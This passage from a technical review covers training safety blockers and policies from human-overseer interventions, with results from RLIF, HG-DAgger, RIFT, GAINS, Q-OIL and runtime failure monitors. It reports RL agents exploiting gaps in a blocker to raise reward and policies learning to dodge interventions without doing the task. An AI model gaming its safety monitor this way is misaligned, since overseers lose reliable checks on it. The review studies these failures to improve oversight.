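where *σ* again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An overseer with an ability of 2 labels a clip of difficulty 0 correctly 88% of the time, but a clip of difficulty 3 only 27% of the time.

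In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) estimated labelers' abilities and items' difficulties without knowing the right answers, and used the estimates in a forward correction while training a classifier. They compared this with other ways of learning from several people's labels on six data sets. Some methods improved on majority voting in F1, which combines precision and recall. But no method significantly improved both F1 and calibration (if a classifier is well calibrated, a score of 0.1 corresponds to danger one time in ten). The methods with the best F1 seemed to be poorly calibrated.

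This matters for blockers because a team that sets a threshold of 0.01 assumes the score means what it appears to mean. After training with such a method, the team should set the threshold again using clips with known answers. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the approach needs several people to label the same clips.

### How many labels an early blocker needed

Little published work measures how a blocker improves with more labels. An early example, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019), used two tiny simulated worlds. In one, Island Navigation, an agent must reach a goal without stepping into the water. The blockers learned from a person's decisions, as in the Atari games.

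The researchers collected labels from two kinds of agent. One learned to predict the results of its actions and used the predictions to plan, while the other learned only by trial and error. The table shows the blockers' recall and precision on data held back from training. Recall is the share of labelled dangers they stopped, and precision is the share of their blocks that were right.

| Labelled steps | Planning agent: accuracy / precision / recall | Trial-and-error agent: accuracy / precision / recall |
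|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% / 69.4% / 100% | 57% / 53% / 98% |
| 750 | 85% / 80% / 92% | 55% / 52% / 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% / 81% / 100% | 78% / 70% / 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 86% / 78% / 100% |

The planning agent produced a better blocker with the same number of labels. Prakash and colleagues think this was because the agent explored more randomly, which gave the blocker a better mix of examples.

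The high recall is weak evidence that the blockers worked well. Judging by the figures, about half the test examples were dangerous, so a program that blocked everything would have had 100% recall and about 49% accuracy. The trial-and-error blocker with 750 labels barely did better. The planning agent's blocker with 1,000 labels stopped every dangerous move in the test, but also about one in five safe ones. With the same error rates on the log of 100,000 actions, it would block more than 20,000 safe actions to stop 500 dangerous ones.

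Blockers that missed few or no dangers in the test data still let many through in use. The researchers ran both systems with blockers trained on 1,000 steps. In Island Navigation, the trial-and-error agent entered the water 157 times during training, compared with 188 times without a blocker. The planning system, which later switched to trial and error, entered it 22 times instead of 100. The paper doesn't explain the gap between test results and use, but the agents may have reached situations that were rare in the test data.

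### How label errors do harm in use

A blocker's errors matter more when the agent it monitors is still learning. Suppose a blocker misses one in 1,000 dangerous actions in tests. If one of the missed actions brings extra reward, the agent will learn to repeat it, and the blocker may then miss a far larger share of dangerous actions in use. The agent also receives no penalty to discourage it from entering a region wrongly labelled safe.

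The Road Runner agent shows the difference between accidental failures and failures that raise the agent's reward. The early spikes in its death rate came with lower rewards, so the agent had no incentive to repeat the behavior that caused them. Waiting for the coyote at the top of the screen raised its reward, and the deaths continued. In preliminary experiments, agents had found other gaps in an even earlier blocker. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for inputs that the network misclassifies.

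Needless blocks do a different kind of harm, because they can prevent an agent from learning a task by stopping the actions it requires. If the only route to the goal crosses a bridge and the blocker always stops the agent there, the agent never gets the reward for reaching the goal. It may also learn to avoid the bridge because it is penalized when blocked.

A moderate number of needless blocks seems to do little damage. In the 2019 experiments, agents learned faster with the imperfect blockers than without them, and Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that blocking slowed learning compared with penalties alone. The agent can usually find another way to make progress when the blocks are scattered, but the same number at one essential point can make the task impossible.

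Raising the threshold enough for the agent to learn unblocks it in one place but reduces protection everywhere. Suppose nervous overseers often took over at a narrow bridge, and driving across it therefore scores 0.35. A threshold of 0.36 lets the car cross. But the approach to the hidden obstacle scores only 0.32 at 38 metres, so the blocker would now not intervene until 36 metres, which is too late. Relabelling the clips from the bridge would let the car cross without changing the threshold.

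## Learning a penalty or a policy from interventions instead of a blocker

A blocker stops individual dangerous actions, but the policy can keep proposing them. Engineers can also use the intervention log to change the policy so that it proposes fewer of them. They then have to decide what the policy should learn from an intervention. If a safety driver brakes for a stopped lorry, the policy could copy the braking, avoid whatever led up to it, or treat the braking as something worth trying. This choice determines how much harm a late or mistaken intervention does.

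### Copying the correction

The simplest way to learn from a person is to copy demonstrations. But when a car trained this way makes a small error, it enters a state that no demonstration covers, and its errors grow. DAgger, an older method, addresses this by collecting the expert's actions in states that the learning policy reaches. Control passes between the expert and the policy at random, and people steer poorly when the car responds to their steering only some of the time.

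Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, gave the person full control instead. The overseer takes over when the car enters an unsafe state, steers it back to safety and then returns control. The policy trains on some initial demonstrations and on the overseer's actions during these recoveries. In a test on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and a policy trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. The test used only five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues treat the results as a reason for further testing.

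HG-DAgger discards what the car did on its own, including the mistake that made the takeover necessary. In the example of the hidden obstacle, an overseer who takes over at 34 metres adds examples of hard braking from 34 metres onwards, but none of driving between 60 and 36 metres. A policy that copies these examples learns to brake at 34 metres, which is too late to avoid hitting the obstacle with the blocker's lag. Demonstrations of whole drives can supply the missing examples, because a person who drives the entire way will usually brake earlier. Kelly and colleagues warn against using the method where people can't recognise and react to danger quickly.

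### Penalising the step before an intervention

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that recognising a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Their method gives a reward of −1 to the last step before an intervention and 0 to every other step, then uses reinforcement learning to find the policy with the fewest penalties. The training data can include the overseer's own actions, but the policy doesn't have to copy them.

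The penalty reaches earlier steps through the critic, a learned function that predicts the future reward of an action. The critic trains towards

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* × (best *Q* in the next state),

where *r* is the immediate reward and the discount *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a car passes through five states on its way to an obstacle, and in each it can continue or brake. Braking in states 1 to 3 stops the car in time, so the overseer doesn't intervene. From state 4 on, braking comes too late, and the overseer takes over after state 5 whatever the car does. The table shows the critic's values with *γ* = 0.9, next to the score of a classifier trained on the same labels.

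| State | Value of continuing | Value of braking | Classifier's score for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The classifier acts in state 5, which is too late. The policy brakes in state 3, the last state in which braking helps, and nobody had to choose a look-back window. The penalty spreads no further back because a car in state 2 can still avoid the intervention by braking one step later.

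This works only if the training data include some early braking. Otherwise the critic has to extrapolate what braking in state 3 would lead to. The danger also has to last until the overseer reacts. If the car passes too close to a cyclist in state 2 and the overseer intervenes in state 5, on an empty road, the penalty is assigned to driving on an empty road. If state 5 looks like other empty roads, the critic averages the penalty with thousands of harmless steps, and little of it propagates back to the close pass.

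The critic spreads mistaken penalties in the same way. Suppose state 5 is the approach to a popular motorway exit, where drivers take over to leave on 40% of trips. The average penalty there is −0.4, so continuing is worth −0.36 in state 4 and −0.32 in state 3. If pulling over in state 3 is worth 0, the policy pulls over. A blocker with a threshold of 0.5 would let the car continue, but the policy has no threshold and picks the action with the higher value. Even a 1% takeover rate would make it pull over, because the car gets no reward for arriving.

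### How RLIF performed

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated walking robots and a robot hand that turns a pen. A program acted as the overseer. In some runs, it intervened with a probability of about 95% when its own action was better than the policy's by more than a margin *δ*, according to a separately trained value function. In other runs, it intervened at random moments. The table gives scores averaged over three levels of overseer skill, where 100 is the score of a reference expert.

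| Task | RLIF, informed timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| One-legged hopper | 109 | 91 | 49 |

RLIF's advantage over HG-DAgger was largest with poor overseers. In the hopper task, an overseer whose own control reached only 15% of the reference score produced a policy that scored 108 with RLIF, compared with 25 with HG-DAgger. Informed timing clearly helped, but the score of 91 with random timing is puzzling, because random interventions carry no information about which actions are bad. Perhaps the learner's initial examples had no penalties, so even random penalties pushed the policy towards those examples.

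RLIF also worked with a person supervising a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance, succeeding every time after about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

A theoretical result in the same paper explains why a poor driver can be a good overseer. It distinguishes the overseer's own policy from the better policy that they may have in mind when judging the robot. Under the paper's assumptions, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

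min(shortfall of the policy in mind, shortfall of the overseer's own policy) + *δε*/(1 − *γ*),

where *ε* measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from theirs. For DAgger, the bound contains only the overseer's own shortfall. With *γ* = 0.99, the last term is 100 times *δε*, so the bound promises little when the overseer tolerates large mistakes. An overseer who steps in only for danger does exactly that, because a policy can do its job very badly without endangering anyone.

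### The lander that never lands

Pronovost and colleagues showed how this can fail in a simulation where a spacecraft has to land and a program stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid these interventions by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away.

Pronovost and colleagues consider the set of policies that trigger the fewest interventions, and call interventions informative to the extent that all policies in the set do the task about equally well. An overseer who steps in at every departure from the best policy leaves only that policy in the set, while one who steps in only at one particular bad action leaves almost every policy in it, including many useless ones.

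This conflicts with what a blocker needs. Keeping only the safety interventions in the log gives a blocker better labels but gives a policy less information about its task. The robot operators in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues stepped in when progress stalled. Such interventions would be poor labels for a blocker, but they could help a policy learn not to leave a lander hovering forever.

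Pronovost and colleagues' own method, RIFT, gets the missing information from the policy that the system had before anyone intervened. It maximises the discounted sum of

−*φ*(*s*, *a*) − *ω* × (difference between the new policy and the original one in state *s*),

where *φ* is the probability of an intervention and *ω* is a small weight, 0.001 in the lander tests. As *ω* approaches zero, the method in effect looks for policies that avoid interventions and rewards each action with the logarithm of its probability under the original policy. If the original policy descended gently with probability 0.20 and flew away with probability 0.01, these actions earn −1.6 and −4.6. RLIF treats them as equal.

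The original policy therefore has to know something about the task. When RIFT started from a policy trained only to avoid interventions, which landed successfully nearly half the time, the success rate hardly changed.

### Delayed, needless and missing interventions

The same team tested deliberately imperfect interventions in the lander simulation. They first made every intervention late by a fixed number of steps.

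| Delay in steps | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

The RLIF figures vary widely between runs, so the rise from 27% to 35% means little. The simulation runs at 50 steps per second, so a delay of 32 steps is only 0.64 seconds, which is short for a person. The critic can carry penalties back to earlier steps, but this evidently doesn't guarantee that a method will cope with human delay. RIFT's success despite the delay doesn't show that it identifies the right moment.

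The next table shows success when the program added needless stops or left out justified ones.

| Error | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 99% |
| Needless stop in 60% of otherwise good episodes | 56% | 95% |
| Needless stop in 95% | 38% | 85% |
| Needless stop in 99% | 59% | 61% |
| 90% of justified stops missing at each step | 45% | 99% |
| 99% missing at each step | 20% | 95% |

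Missing interventions do less damage to RIFT than needless ones. If 90% of needed interventions are missing, the average penalty shrinks from −1 to −0.1 but stays in the right place. A needless intervention ends the episode, so the learner doesn't reach the states that would have followed.

When the program recorded stops as the true end of an episode instead of as an interruption, the policy drifted towards avoiding them even though the penalty was zero, and its success rate fell sharply.

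The errors in these tests are easier to learn from than a human overseer's would be. The program decided independently at each step whether to leave out a stop. If a danger lasts ten steps, an overseer that misses it at 90% of steps still has a 65% chance of catching it at least once, but a person who overlooks a cyclist overlooks them at every step. The needless stops were also spread evenly across behaviours, whereas takeovers at motorway exits always penalise the same behaviour.

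A further test, with an overcautious overseer, gave more encouraging results. The overseer, a program, intervened even at descent speeds that a good policy would use, and RIFT's policies adapted by approaching the landing area more slowly. Some circled back for a second attempt when the first failed.

### Allowing for inconsistent overseers

RLIF's critic predicts only the average future reward, which hides disagreement between interventions. If the same push sometimes leads to success and sometimes to a takeover, the average describes neither outcome. Zhang and colleagues, whose operators had marked the same videos at different times, therefore gave GAINS a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns. The robot receives a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 1 for the step before an intervention or for a safety violation. Before acting, the robot samples several candidate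 actions and chooses the one with the highest average return over the lower part of the predicted distribution.

Suppose a hard push returns 10 in 60% of cases and −1 in the other 40%, while a gentle push always returns 5. The averages are 5.6 and 5, so an ordinary critic gives the hard push a higher value. If the critic averages only the worst 70% of outcomes, the hard push is worth 3.7 and the gentle push is still worth 5, so the robot pushes gently.

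GAINS achieved a 22% higher success rate than RLIF. In the simulated tasks, people decided when to intervene, but trained policies supplied the corrections. In two tasks on real robots, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, people also supplied the corrections. GAINS reached more than 90% success on these two tasks within 35 to 60 minutes.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from handling inconsistency. In a task with boxes, choosing actions without the extra caution lowered success by 13.4% and added 28 safety violations on average. Success fell by 30.7% when the team undid a change to the critic's loss, which was meant to give rare successes more influence and has little to do with inconsistent overseers.

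Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, use the inconsistency itself as a guide. People pick up a decorative knot in much the same way each time, but they fumble in different ways when hanging it on a hook. The method, SiLRI, fits a model of the human's average action *β*(*s*) and its spread *σ*(*s*), and allows the policy *π* to differ from the human by

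|*π*(*s*) − *β*(*s*)| ≤ *κσ*(*s*),

where *κ* is a constant. A learned weight *λ*(*s*) enforces the limit in the policy's loss:

loss = [−*Q*(*s*, *π*(*s*)) + *λ*(*s*) |*π*(*s*) − *β*(*s*)|²] / (*λ*(*s*) + 1).

The weight grows where the policy deviates too far and shrinks towards zero elsewhere. With *λ* = 0 the policy learns only from the critic, and with *λ* = 9 copying gets nine tenths of the total weight.

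The team compared SiLRI with HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning method that trains on the robot's own data and on human corrections, with a reward for success. It neither penalises interventions nor copies the corrections directly. On real robots with human operators, SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time, 18 minutes sooner. HG-DAgger did noticeably better than the reinforcement learning methods in the first ten minutes, but in the knot task its success rate fell to 40% as more clumsy corrections entered the data. SiLRI reached a stable 100% after an hour.

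Copying also made the policy fragile. In a bin-closing task, HG-DAgger succeeded in 93% of normal trials but only 7% of trials in which someone moved the bin. SiLRI succeeded in 93% of trials with the moved bin.

Zhao and colleagues found the timing of interventions critical. Stepping in at every small mistake slowed learning, so they wrote a procedure for their operators to follow. SiLRI's central assumption, that consistent corrections are reliable, is also risky where safety is concerned. If every overseer brakes equally late, SiLRI will copy the late braking most closely.

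### Rewarding the correction

Teegavarapu and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their finding that people intervene after progress has stalled. If the last step before a takeover is no worse than the steps around it, penalising it makes little sense. The corrections aren't good enough to copy outright either. The team estimates they would take about three times as many steps to reach the goal as the best actions. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for the actions people took during interventions, to encourage it to explore in that direction.

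A bonus can spread to earlier states, just as a penalty can. If the overseer's action in state 5 of the chain earns a bonus of 0.5, an ordinary critic would value continuing at 0.45 in state 4 and 0.41 in state 3, while braking in state 3 is worth 0. The policy would learn to continue into danger so that the overseer takes over.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which train towards

*Q*<sub>task</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γQ*<sub>task</sub>(*s*′, *a*′),

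*Q*<sub>optimistic</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *r* + bonus + *γQ*<sub>task</sub>(*s*′, *a*′).

Here *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and the policy's action there, and *r* is the reward for completing the task. The policy follows the optimistic critic, but the bonus never enters the task critic, so the bonus can't propagate to earlier steps. The bonuses become rarer as interventions do. In simulation, success stayed stable as the bonus rose from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas with a single critic, success declined as the bonus grew.

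*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) combines all three ideas. Its critic learns a value of 1 for the overseer's action and −1 for the action it replaced, and the policy also copies the overseer. The method uses no other reward, and the same critic spreads these values to other states. In the chain, continuing in state 4 would get a value of 0.9, because the best action in state 5 is the overseer's. This is the same flaw in principle, although two real robots learned to avoid obstacles and to follow a person within 15 minutes.

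### Failure or hint?

Whether to penalise or reward depends on what can be inferred from the timing of an intervention. If overseers react to bad actions, the step before an intervention should be penalised. Tests by Luo and colleagues support this reading, since informed and random timing gave different results, but in those tests a program, not a person, intervened because the action was bad. The GAINS results, where people chose when to intervene, also offer some support. After disturbances, GAINS recovered in 80.3% of simulated trials, 43% better than HIL-SERL, which does not explicitly use the timing. The two methods also differ in other ways, so timing may explain only part of the gap.

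The evidence for treating corrections as hints comes more directly from people. Four participants supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in all, and Q-OIL did best. HG-DAgger made some progress, but RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the budget of 8,000 to 12,000 steps. On a real robot arm with one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. Q-OIL also succeeded in 50% of trials on a task where a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag. A method that combined copying with reinforcement learning never completed that task.

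Results with simulated overseers are weak evidence here because the choice of overseer can change which method performs best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the six methods using different programs as overseers. HG-DAgger benefited when the program reacted to poor actions, and HIL-SERL benefited when it intervened at random. Only a program that reacted to stalled progress reproduced the ranking obtained with people. The table shows the overseer used in each set of tests.

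| Tests | Who decided when to intervene | Who supplied the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues, driving | People | People |
| Luo and colleagues, simulated tasks | A program | A trained policy |
| Luo and colleagues, robot arm | A person | A person |
| Pronovost and colleagues, all tests | A program | Nobody, since a stop ended the episode |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulated tasks | People | Trained policies |
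| Zhang and colleagues, real robots | People | People |
| Zhao and colleagues, real robots | People | People |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues, large simulated comparison | A program | A trained policy |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues, four participants and real robots | People | People |
| Peng and colleagues, driving simulator | A program | A trained policy |
| Peng and colleagues, mobile robots | People | People |

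Reading interventions as hints currently has the better evidence for teaching a robot arm a task, but it is much less suitable for teaching a system to avoid danger. If an overseer brakes just before a collision and the car still reaches its destination, the collision never appears in the data and the trip earns its full reward. If the method only rewards the braking, nothing lowers the value of the approach to the collision, whereas a penalty on the approach at least records that something went wrong.

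### Why a well-trained policy is not a check

A policy that seldom triggers interventions may be safe, or it may have learned to do dangerous things that its overseers don't notice, in which case the low intervention rate is misleading. A blocker trained on the same labels would miss the same dangerous actions, but engineers can test it separately by giving it dangerous actions and counting how many it stops. They can also keep the blocker when they replace the policy, as Saunders and colleagues did when they used their Pong blocker to protect agents that weren't involved in its training. When training produces only a policy, engineers have to establish that each new version is safe.

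If the critic served as the blocker, stopping every action with a value below some threshold, it would miss the actions it overrates. The policy tends to find those actions because it is trained to choose the ones the critic rates highest. Zhang and colleagues describe robots that kept returning to undesirable states even after repeated corrections, and they attribute this partly to such overrating.

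Some methods keep a separate check. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks side by side and measured doubt by how much their proposed actions disagreed. They set a threshold by averaging the doubt recorded at the last quarter of takeovers. Simulated drives that started below the threshold had one twelfth the collision rate of drives that started above it. Late takeovers could also distort this threshold, making it too high if doubt rises as the car gets into trouble.

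Doubt also measures unfamiliarity, and a familiar situation can be dangerous. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan describe a simulated car that headed in the wrong direction while its doubt remained low. A classifier trained to imitate human interventions made the opposite mistake and called for help at a safe moment, probably because people had been overcautious near similar places.

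Xue and colleagues train a separate gating program that determines when to hand control to a person. The person then says whether the request was justified and whether their latest correction went better than the previous one. These judgements are used to train the gating program, while the driving policy receives a penalty of −1 for the step before each handover. People don't have to watch constantly, and they can judge a request with less time pressure than when deciding to intervene. But the program can only send requests, so someone still has to be ready to take over.

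## Testing the blocker and updating it after deployment

A test on held-back intervention labels measures only how well a blocker agrees with its overseers, including when they are wrong. In the example of the car and the hidden obstacle, a blocker that copied the overseers' timing exactly would match every held-back label, but the car would still collide on 33% of its approaches.

### Scoring the same episodes twice

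The table shows seven invented episodes. In the first four, the car drives at 20 metres per second towards a stopped lorry, and the blocker's point of no return is 37.3 metres from the lorry. The blocker agrees with the overseer if both act at the same log entry or neither acts.

| Episode | Overseer acts | Blocker acts | Agreement? | Outcome with the blocker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped lorry | At 46 m | At 46 m | Yes | Car stops in time |
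| Stopped lorry | At 36 m | At 36 m | Yes | Collision |
| Stopped lorry | At 34 m | At 34 m | Yes | Collision |
| Stopped lorry | At 34 m | At 44 m | No | Car stops in time |
| Motorway exit | Takes over to leave | Blocks | Yes | Needless block |
| Car scrapes a parked van | No | No | Yes | Damage |
| Empty road | No | No | Yes | Nothing happens |

The blocker agrees with the overseer in six of the seven episodes but gets only three of them right. Its one disagreement prevents a collision. Applying a look-back window to the test labels would correct the lorry episodes if the team had estimated the delay well, but not the exit or the van.

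### Yardsticks that don't depend on the overseer

In a simulator, a team can run each situation twice from the same starting point, with and without the blocker. If only the run without the blocker ends in harm, the block was justified and came in time. If both end in harm, the blocker missed the danger or acted too late. If neither does, any block was needless. If only the run with the blocker ends in harm, the blocker caused it, for example by braking hard in front of a lorry that was following closely. Labels from overseers who worked without a blocker can't reveal this kind of error.

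The team has to define harm first. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) tested openpilot in simulation and counted a failure whenever the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. The paper compared its results with manufacturers' disengagement rates, the only real-world figures available, but with strong caveats.

A single run may also have been harmless by luck. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) varied simulated drives that had not failed to see which close encounters could turn into failures. It then trained a classifier to predict this from the minimum time to collision, the distance and the relative speed. The classifier found 64 to 86% of the failure-prone encounters in all but one scenario, but only 12 to 41% of its warnings were right. These three measures are evidently a poor guide to which near misses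 are dangerous. It is better to run each test situation many times with small changes and record how often it ends in harm.

Simulations cover only the hazards that someone has programmed, and they need realistic sensor data. Some of the openpilot failures involved direct sunlight, so the result depends partly on how well the simulator reproduces glare.

Staged hazards on a closed track test the real sensors and brakes, but a team can stage only a few. If a blocker stops the car in all of 30 trials, it could still miss up to 9.5% of dangers. After 100 trials without a miss, the upper limit is 3%. The props should differ from those in the training data, or the blocker may have learned only to recognise a particular foam car.

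For ordinary traffic, a team can ask a panel to judge recorded clips, and the panel should not know what the overseer or the blocker did. The panel can find dangers that no overseer marked, but it sees only what the camera recorded, and often nobody can tell what would have happened next. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) quotes a Tesla user who presses the accelerator when turning left through a gap in oncoming traffic, because finding out whether the car would speed up enough is too risky. A panel watching a clip of such a turn wouldn't know whether the car would have sped up enough without the driver.

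### What to measure

The warning time is the time between the block and the point of no return:

*W* = *t*<sub>no return</sub> − *t*<sub>block</sub>.

In the braking example, the point of no return comes 1.13 seconds after the obstacle appears. A block after 0.8 seconds has a warning time of 0.33 seconds, while a block after 1.3 seconds is too late, with a warning time of −0.17 seconds. The average warning time can be positive even when some blocks come too late. For example, four blocks with a warning time of 0.8 seconds and one with −0.2 seconds average 0.6 seconds, although one approach in five ends in a collision. The team should therefore report the whole distribution, especially its lower end.

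The rate of missed dangers is the share of dangerous situations in which the blocker did nothing or acted after the point of no return. It should count situations rather than log entries, because a blocker that acts at 44 metres lets eight earlier entries, from 60 to 46 metres, pass without harm.

Needless blocks are easiest to interpret as a number per hour of operation, together with their share of all blocks. The threshold affects all three measures, so results at a single threshold are weak evidence of which of two blockers is better. *ActProbe* (2026), which predicts robot failures from the robot's planned movements, compares detectors on the best combinations of accuracy and earliness that each can reach. It scored 12.7% higher on average than the other detectors on a measure that summarises these combinations.

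The team should break down all three measures by the overseer on duty when the situation was recorded, the hour of the shift and the logged reason for any intervention. Calculating the same figures for the overseers' own interventions also helps, because a weakness that the blocker shares with the overseers probably came from the labels.

| Pattern in the results | Likely error in the labels |
|---|---|
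| The blocker recognises the right hazards, but warning times are short or negative, especially at high speed | Late interventions |
| Needless blocks well before places where hazards are common | A look-back window that is too long |
| Missed dangers in situations that one overseer mostly covered | That overseer's high threshold or blind spot |
| Missed dangers in situations recorded mainly late in the shift | Declining attention |
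| Needless blocks where the logged reasons are route, comfort or slow progress | Interventions that had nothing to do with safety |
| Middling scores for situations that several overseers covered | Different thresholds |
| A staged hazard that both the blocker and all overseers miss | A shared blind spot |

These patterns are only clues, because darkness could also cause missed dangers late in the shift if shifts end at night. To check a suspicion, the team can train a second blocker without the suspect labels and test both blockers on the same hazards.

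The groups also quickly become small. If the blocker misses four of ten hazards from one overseer's shifts and one of ten from another's, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

### Predicting the failures of cars

Several teams have trained classifiers to predict when a car will need a human to intervene. Their results show how much reported accuracy depends on what counts as a failure.

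Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used about 150,000 recorded driving sequences from Switzerland. They trained one network to predict a human driver's speed and steering from video. They labelled a scene hazardous if the network's predictions differed from the human's driving by more than a set amount. They trained a second network to predict from the video whether such a difference would occur within the next two seconds, so some warnings would give much less than two seconds' notice.

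The team imagined a car that hands control to a person in the scenes with the highest predicted risk. When only large differences (10 degrees of steering or 5 km/h) counted as failures and a person drove 10% of the time, this was 52.5% better on the team's measure of safety than handing over at regular intervals. With the strictest definition of failure (5 degrees or 2 km/h), the gain was 6.9%.

These labels record where the first network's steering differed from the human's, not where a human took over or the car was in danger. The first network didn't know the route, so it often failed to predict the driver's steering at intersections. Turning and going straight on can both be safe, but the scene would count as hazardous if the network predicted the wrong one. If the human passed too close to a cyclist and the network predicted the same steering, the scene would count as safe. The study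 is good evidence that a network can learn to predict where another network will deviate from a human, but it doesn't show that the warnings would prevent accidents.

Kuhn's thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), came closer to a blocker by using real disengagements from six months of test drives by BMW development cars around Munich. It includes work published from 2020 onwards. Kuhn used the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements and as many random ten-second sequences without one, about 14 hours in all, and trained separate classifiers on the car's motion, planned path and camera images.

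| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speed, steering and acceleration | 78.8% |
| Planned path | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three combined | 89.1% |

The combined classifier predicted more than 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with false alarms in fewer than 15% of the uneventful sequences. A version without the planned path, described in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), had a false alarm rate of 20%.

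Half the test sequences ended in a disengagement, a much higher share than in normal driving. *Efficient Black-box Assessment* cites a rate of one disengagement per hour, which the company behind openpilot claimed in 2018. An hour has 360 ten-second stretches, so at that rate a classifier with 15% false alarms would give about 54 false warnings for each disengagement. That many false warnings might be acceptable from a dashboard light, but a blocker that stopped the car 54 times an hour would be useless.

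Kuhn scored the classifiers against disengagements rather than danger. Safety drivers triggered some disengagements, and the car's own safety system triggered others. Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement would have led to a crash, and suggests separating the drivers' disengagements from the system's in future work because the drivers' interventions reveal situations the car would have missed. The seven seconds are counted back from the disengagement, so they don't show how much time remained before a crash became unavoidable.

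The long warning may also mean that the classifier recognises difficult places more than developing dangers. According to *Introspective Failure Prediction*, the image classifier learned to detect generally challenging situations, such as crowded intersections. A blocker has to identify which action is dangerous there.

More worryingly, the motion classifier learned to associate low speed with failure, because cars in the data drove more slowly before disengagements than at other times. On average, cars were going more than 50% faster in the disengagements it missed than in those it caught. Fast approaches have the earliest point of no return, so a blocker with this weakness would fail when it had the least time to recover.

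Kuhn also describes two earlier methods. One compared the steering of Tesla's Autopilot with a separate network's and predicted disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy. The other measured a steering network's uncertainty and predicted 73% of simulated crashes three seconds ahead. The second figure is more relevant to safety because it refers to crashes. On the BMW data, Kuhn's image classifier outperformed both methods by a wide margin, so accuracy measured on one system may not carry over to another.

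### Monitors for robot arms

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) trained a monitor on human interventions in two simulated and two real tasks, such as threading and gear assembly. The monitor's classifier learned to recognise the states just before an intervention. A second model generated 200 predictions of the robot's next ten steps, and the classifier scored the predicted states. The robot asked for human help if the average score was high in at least five of the last ten states, which reduced false alarms. It also asked for help in states unlike any in the human demonstrations.

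To test the monitor, an operator watched the robot and intervened as usual. The researchers then divided the number of steps that both the operator and the monitor marked as failures by the number that either marked. This overlap was between 0.205 and 0.317, compared with 0.044 to 0.197 for three other methods. The monitor predicted the operator better than the other methods did, but only one person supervised each task.

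The overlap score doesn't distinguish early warnings from late ones. Suppose the operator marks steps 101 to 120. A monitor that marks steps 91 to 110 has 10 steps in common with the operator, out of 30 marked by either, and scores 0.33. A monitor that marks steps 111 to 130 also scores 0.33, although its warning comes 20 steps later. The team's other measure, the average distance between predicted and actual interventions, has the same limitation.

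Liu and colleagues also measured how often the robot completed its task with human help, a measure that doesn't depend on the intervention labels. In the third round, the rate was 92.5% for packing coffee pods and 82.9% for assembling gears, compared with 57.5% and 70.0% for the main rival method. This is better evidence that the warnings were useful. But a robot can hit someone's hand and still complete its task, so a high completion rate doesn't show that the robot worked safely.

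Newer monitors often don't use intervention labels. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) built a monitor using only successful runs. It raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its proposed actions are unusually uncertain, both at once. They set the thresholds so that a chosen share of successful runs would stay below them from start to finish, which limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee a limit on missed failures. In five environments, the monitor was more accurate and gave earlier warnings than the methods it was compared with.

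*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on successful and failed runs, then added a model that predicts the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. A blocker has to make the same judgement. Training on real outcomes avoids the overseer's delay, but it requires failures. That is acceptable when the failure is a robot dropping a block, but not when it is a car hitting a pedestrian.

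| Study | Training data | Warning | Scored against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hecker and colleagues | Differences between a network and human drivers | Up to 2 s | Differences of the same kind |
| Kuhn | Disengagements by drivers and by the car | 7 s before the disengagement | Disengagements |
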